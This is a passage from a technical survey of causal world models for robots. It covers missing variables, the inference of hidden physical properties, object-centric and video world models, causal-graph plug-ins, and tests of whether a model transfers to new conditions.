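The robot's model has no variable for wetness. In the log, 5% of fast turns end in a slip, so the model represents slipping on a fast turn as a random event with probability 0.05.

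| | Model without wetness | Model with wetness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fast turn works, at the start of the day | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance that the next one works, after a slip | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Best choice after a slip | Fast | Slow |

The first model is right on average, but it can't learn from a slip, so the robot will keep taking fast turns all day, however often it falls. A longer log makes the 5% estimate more precise but doesn't make the model more useful.

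A model with a missing variable also gives bad explanations, since it can only attribute the robot's slip to chance. The explanation gets worse if a variable in the model is correlated with the missing one. Suppose the cleaners mop on the days when the robot carries laundry. The model will then treat laundry as a cause of slipping, so the robot will turn slowly when it carries laundry, even on a dry floor, and fast when it carries medicine, even on a wet one. Kori and Russo therefore assume that every relevant common cause is recorded in the data or can be inferred from them.

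### Detecting a missing variable

If the noise really is independent, one slip tells us nothing about the next turn. In the hospital log, however, a fast turn that follows a slip on the same day fails half the time. Several checks can reveal this kind of pattern:

1. *Look for runs of errors.* According to the model, the chance of three or more slips in five fast turns is about 0.1%. On a wet floor it is 50%. A robot that sees such a run should stop relying on the 5% and slow down.
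2. *Sort the errors* by place, time, object and the people nearby. Errors that cluster at one corner or on certain mornings suggest where to look.
3. *Check their direction.* Random errors average out. If a block always stops a few centimetres short, the friction in the model is probably too low.
4. *Compare the inferred noise* from successive steps. If it is correlated, something the model leaves out is persisting.

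A robot that makes thousands of these checks will get some false alarms, so it should respond with a small precaution before anyone rewrites the model. Clusters of errors also don't identify the missing cause, since oil or worn tyres could cause the same slips as water. Some missing causes produce no clusters. The magnet in the earlier example produced none because its effect changed at random at every step. An influence that stayed constant during training causes no errors until it changes.

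The designer can repair the model without knowing the cause by adding a hidden variable with two values, "fast turns are safe today" and "fast turns are risky today". After a slip, the usual belief update shifts probability toward the second value. Much recent work similarly uses neural networks to learn hidden variables from data.

### Inferring mass and friction

Two blocks can look the same and respond differently to a push. *CoPhy* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2019) uses this to test counterfactual prediction. A program receives six seconds of simulated video, such as a tower of blocks falling over. It then receives a changed starting position, with one block moved or removed, and predicts where the objects would have ended up. The masses and friction are the same in both runs, but the program is not given their values.

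Their program, CoPhyNet, works in three steps:

1. It finds the objects in each frame.
2. A recurrent neural network reads each object's movements in the original run, along with its interactions with the other objects. The network's final internal state serves as an estimate of that object's hidden properties.
3. Another network predicts the new run from the changed start and these estimates.

This follows the usual procedure of inferring the noise, making the change and recomputing, but it infers lasting physical properties instead of the noise. The table shows mean squared errors in position, which are on different scales for the three kinds of scene. The ordinary model receives only the changed starting conditions.

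| Test | Ordinary model | Copy the original run | CoPhyNet | Ordinary model given the true properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of 3 blocks | 0.318 | 0.601 | 0.294 | 0.296 |
| Tower of 4, trained on 3 | 0.524 | 0.846 | 0.482 | 0.467 |
| 4 bouncing balls | 4.785 | 2.688 | 1.978 | 2.069 |
| 6 balls, trained on 4 | 4.661 | 2.488 | 1.899 | 2.564 |
| Collisions | 0.701 | 0.665 | 0.173 | 0.332 |

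Watching the original run reduced the error in every test, but by only 8% for three-block towers. For balls and collisions, copying the original positions beat the ordinary model, so copying is the harder baseline there. In a separate test on three-block towers, a simple classifier predicted each block's mass and friction from CoPhyNet's estimates. It got both right for 66% of the blocks, compared with 25% by guessing. The estimates contain information about these hidden properties but are far from exact.

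CoPhyNet is never given the true masses, but its training requires the correct positions in both runs. With real blocks, we could get these positions by putting the same blocks back and running the experiment again, since their mass and friction would not have changed. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapts the method to reinforcement learning agents.

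*Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for labelled positions by learning to represent objects from images. The paper also uses the term "causal POMDP", but for a POMDP with hidden, unchanging properties that affect both the present state and the next one. Its model estimates these properties for each object from the object's path. It predicted changed runs of two to six balls better than a world model without such estimates. An agent using the model also solved more physics puzzles within 50 attempts than one using an ordinary world model. In these puzzles, the agent adds one object to a scene to make, say, a green ball touch a blue one.

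Li and colleagues prove that the effects of interventions can be computed if the estimates converge to the true hidden properties. The theorem doesn't specify when the estimates will converge, and often they can't. *Filtered-CoPhy* (2022), a later version of the benchmark, points out that a stable tower generally doesn't reveal the masses of its blocks. Without those masses, it may be impossible to predict the collisions that follow if removing a block makes the tower fall.

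Even when an object moves, a single push may not be enough to determine its mass. A block of mass m pushed with force F accelerates at F/m − μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.8 m/s². Suppose a 10-newton push accelerates the block at 3.04 m/s². The block could have a mass of 2 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.20, or a mass of 1 kg and a coefficient of 0.71. A second push of 14 newtons would distinguish the two cases, because the heavier block would accelerate at 5.04 m/s² and the lighter one at 7.04 m/s². An agent that needs to know the mass should therefore push with different forces.

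Once the agent has an estimate, it should keep only the lasting properties. For a robot retrying a failed push, *WhatIf* proposes reusing the inferred mass and friction but drawing new random disturbances.

### Hidden conditions in a learned world model

*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to DreamerV3, the agent that learns from rollouts of its own world model. The paper adds DALI, a network that uses a short window of recent observations and actions to summarise the current conditions in a few numbers. DALI learns by predicting the next observation, so nobody has to label gravity or friction.

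In one task, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. During training, gravity ranged from half to one and a half times its normal strength, and the string length varied too. The experimenters tested more extreme values, such as a tenth of normal gravity or double it. In the other task, a simulated walker had to cope with changes in gravity and motor strength. The table shows average scores outside the training range, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results.

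| Task | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 given the true conditions | DALI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, from sensor readings | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Ball in cup, from images | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Walker, from sensor readings | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

DALI nearly doubled the score on the first task and beat agents that were given the true conditions. Röder and colleagues suggest that those agents overfitted to the values from training. But all the agents scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on this task within the training range, so DALI still lost more than half of its performance outside that range. The table also shows only the better of two versions of DALI for each task, and on the walker with images, an agent given the true conditions did better than DALI.

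To see what DALI had learned, Röder and colleagues changed one of its eight numbers and ran the world model again. The simulated ball swung faster, as it would with stronger gravity, but it also moved as if the string were shorter. The time a small swing takes depends only on the string length divided by gravity, which may be why one number represents both. That number is enough to predict swings, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if gravity alone changed.

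With DALI, the designer doesn't have to name the hidden conditions, but those conditions still have to vary during training. An agent trained only on changes in gravity and string length has nothing from which to learn about wind. The method also assumes that conditions stay the same throughout an episode, an assumption that would fail if the hospital floor dried during a delivery.

### Letting the number of objects change

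A model with separate variables for three blocks has no variable for a fourth. Kori and Russo therefore define a causal world model whose state depends on the set of objects currently present. To predict that state, a model can learn one function for how any object affects another and apply it to every ordered pair. It applies the function 6 times for three objects and 12 times for four, with nothing new to learn. This is how CoPhyNet could train on four balls and make predictions for six.

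*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents FIOC-WM, which divides each object's features into those that change and those that don't. The paper argues that no finer division is needed. The agent also learns a policy for producing interactions between objects, and it can combine these interactions to complete longer tasks.

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents an agent called STICA, which represents a scene as a set of objects, plus the action and the reward, and predicts how each will change. Its policy estimates which of these influence the others and gives more attention to the influential ones. On benchmarks with many objects, STICA learned from less experience than the best earlier agents and ended with higher scores.

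These models can still represent only some of the new things they might encounter. Some have a fixed number of slots for objects. Li and colleagues, for example, tried between two and six slots and reported the best setting for each model. Sharing a function between objects helps only with familiar kinds of object. A model trained on wooden blocks can handle another wooden block, but a magnet would need a new mechanism. A list of objects also can't represent a wet floor unless the model treats the floor as an object whose properties can change.

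### Adding a causal graph to a learned model

Many world models compress an image into a list of numbers that people can't interpret. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) inserts a causal graph between the part of the model that compresses the image and the part that predicts the next state. The added module turns the compressed state into a fixed number of variables, links them using a matrix that represents the graph's arrows, and converts the result back into a compressed state.

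The arrows must not form loops. The module enforces this with a penalty on the matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j gives the strength of one arrow:

tr(exp(A ⊙ A)) − d.

Here A ⊙ A squares each entry of A, d is the number of variables, and tr adds up the diagonal of the matrix exponential. A loop lets influence return to the variable where it started, which adds to the diagonal. With two variables and an arrow of strength 0.5 in each direction, the penalty is 0.063, and removing either arrow reduces it to 0.

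Training starts with the original world model. The module is trained next, while the rest stays fixed, using the simulator's true states as labels where they are available. Finally, the prediction network adjusts to the module's output.

Ding and colleagues tested counterfactuals by changing a variable, such as an object's position, and rerunning the simulator. They then had the model select the resulting state from a set of candidates. They tried the module in eight world models. The table shows the average percentage of correct choices.

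| Environment | Without the graph | With the graph | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bodies attracting each other | 12.4 | 23.7 | 7 of 8 |
| Chemistry | 25.0 | 28.3 | 5 of 8 |
| Flat shapes | 45.3 | 48.2 | 4 of 8 |
| Cubes | 25.8 | 26.9 | 5 of 8 |

The largest gains were in the three-body task, where one model rose from 11% to 41%. Across all four environments, 21 of the 32 combinations improved and 10 got worse. Some models also got worse at ordinary prediction. In the chemistry environment, one model's accuracy at predicting ten steps ahead fell from 78% to 25%.

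The graph may not account for most of the improvement. In a further test on the three-body task, a model without the causal module scored 11.5% and the full method scored 31%. When the experimenters kept the new training procedure but bypassed the causal module, the model still scored 27.7%, so most of the improvement in this test came from the other changes to training.

The module doesn't let a closed model add new variables either. Its matrix has a fixed number of rows and columns, and *WhatIf* notes that such a matrix doesn't transfer when objects enter or leave the scene. The graph is also only a linear approximation. Ding and colleagues compared it with the true laws of motion near a single state and found a similar overall pattern of influences.

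### Models that start from video

A video model needs no list of variables, because anything a camera can film can appear in its frames. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's Sora, Google DeepMind's Genie, Nvidia's Cosmos and Meta's V-JEPA 2 as leading examples of large-scale training. If the training videos show people slipping on wet floors, such a model may predict a slip even if no one defined a variable for wetness.

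Shen, Maksutova and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion*, add a written description of the scene, which they call a digital twin. Their program answers a question such as "what if this obstacle were gone?" in four steps:

1. Vision models find the objects in the video and write down each one's type, appearance, position and size.
2. A language model removes the obstacle from the description and writes new descriptions for the frames that follow.
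3. An image editor removes the obstacle from the first frame.
4. A video model generates the rest from the edited frame and the new descriptions.

A person can read the descriptions to see what the language model predicts each object will do. On a benchmark of 519 requests, this method scored between 59 and 64 out of 100, depending on the difficulty of the request, while the best of five video-editing methods scored between 37 and 44. A language model judged the videos on whether they fit the request, so a video of a motorcycle taking a corner impossibly fast could still score well. The method predicts from a starting frame and the requested change, without inferring hidden properties from what happened next, so by the definitions used here its videos show the effects of interventions and aren't counterfactuals.

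Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) train CausalWM, a model with 16 billion parameters, on about 20,000 hours of video of robots and human hands. Given a robot's planned actions or a written instruction, the model first predicts how each point in the image will move, then each point's three-dimensional position, and finally the video. Each prediction can use earlier ones but not later ones. On September 11, 2026, CausalWM ranked first on TriWorldBench, a benchmark for predicting the results of robot actions from several camera views.

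A developer can inspect the steps and spot an error before the model finishes the video, such as a cup that moves before the gripper reaches it. But Xu and colleagues ordered the steps from simple to complex, not from cause to effect. CausalWM predicts the motion in the image first, although in the world objects moving in three dimensions cause that motion. We therefore can't treat a change to one of its steps as an intervention on the scene.

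High scores on video benchmarks don't show that a model's physics is accurate. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) reviews 200 papers on world models and lists recurring faults: objects appear or vanish, shapes drift, collisions look wrong, and the same action has different results at different times. Of the 163 papers that present a model, only 6 present one that lets a user query an object's state or a physical parameter while it runs. With the others, we have to measure the physics from the frames. A dropped ball, for example, should fall four times as far in twice the time, which we can check without knowing the scale of the picture.

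### Will larger models close the gap?

Every approach so far leaves something fixed in advance, and the ones that accept more of the world are harder to inspect.

| Model | What it can take in | What it still fixes | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small causal model | Listed variables | Variables, objects and influences | Every arrow and probability |
| Model with inferred properties | Unmeasured conditions that varied in training | How many numbers describe them | The effect of changing one number |
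| Object-based model | More objects of familiar kinds | Kinds of interaction | Which objects affect each other |
| Video model | Almost anything visible | Little, apart from the camera's view | The frames, but rarely the forces behind them |

The argument for scale is that nobody can list everything in a kitchen or on a street, but a large model can learn from millions of scenes. To predict them all well, it would have to represent mass and friction in some form. Some evidence comes from V-JEPA, which learned from prediction alone that objects continue to exist when hidden, as Chen and Zhu (2026) accept in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* despite their scepticism of video models. Richens and Everitt's theorem also offers some support, since it shows that an agent that adapts well enough to every shift must have learned a causal model, whatever its architecture.

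Chen and Zhu argue that realistic video is poor evidence of such understanding. They distinguish errors of appearance, such as a blurred texture, from errors of dynamics, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. A model can reduce the first kind without reducing the second. *WhatIf* adds that training on recorded transitions doesn't force a model to separate physical laws from the habits of whoever was acting. A larger model may interpolate better between familiar scenes but still fail when masses or contacts change. Wang, Deng and colleagues likewise describe current models as sampling the visual patterns in their training data instead of solving for how the world evolves.

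Both sides are right about different errors. More video should help with floors, objects and movements that vary in the training data and are visible to the camera. But a million more recordings of drivers who see more than the camera would still be confounded. More video also can't reveal the mass of a block that nobody has touched, or settle which of two equations for the stuck rover is right. The confounding and the unknown mass call for different data, for example from randomised actions or a test push, while choosing between the equations calls for an assumption about the mechanism. A large model could learn from this different data as well as a small one could.

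The two kinds of model can also be used together. A robot could use a video model to identify a shiny patch on the floor that might matter, then add a variable for the patch to a small causal model and test whether it slips there more often.

### Testing transfer

To find out whether a model has learned causes that carry over to new conditions, we need to change the conditions one at a time. CausalWorld, a benchmark that Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues released in 2020, allows this in simulated robot manipulation. According to *WhatIf*, an experimenter can set the masses, sizes and colours of objects, as well as properties of the robot and the task. A transfer test can then proceed as follows:

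1. Train the agent on some values of these variables and hold back others.
2. Test it on the training values to get a baseline.
3. Change one variable and leave the rest alone. Report values between the training values separately from values beyond them.
4. Change several variables at once, in combinations the agent has never met.

The pattern of failures is more informative than the average success rate. Suppose a robot pushes blocks to a target in 90% of trials. If its success falls to 50% when only the colours change, it was relying on colour, which doesn't affect how the blocks move. If new colours make no difference but heavier blocks reduce its success to 50%, it correctly ignores colour but can't adjust its force to the mass. Giving it a few practice pushes before the test would show whether it can infer the mass.

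The experiments planned in *WhatIf* would measure the robot's success and also test the model's predictions by comparing actions taken from copies of the same simulator state. They would also vary the number and layout of objects.

But a simulator is also a closed model, because an experimenter can change only the variables its designers listed. A robot could therefore pass every test in CausalWorld and still fall on a wet floor. A partial remedy is to have a second team choose the changes and keep them secret from the model's builders. The test should then score whether the robot detects that its predictions are failing and slows down, even if it never identifies the cause.
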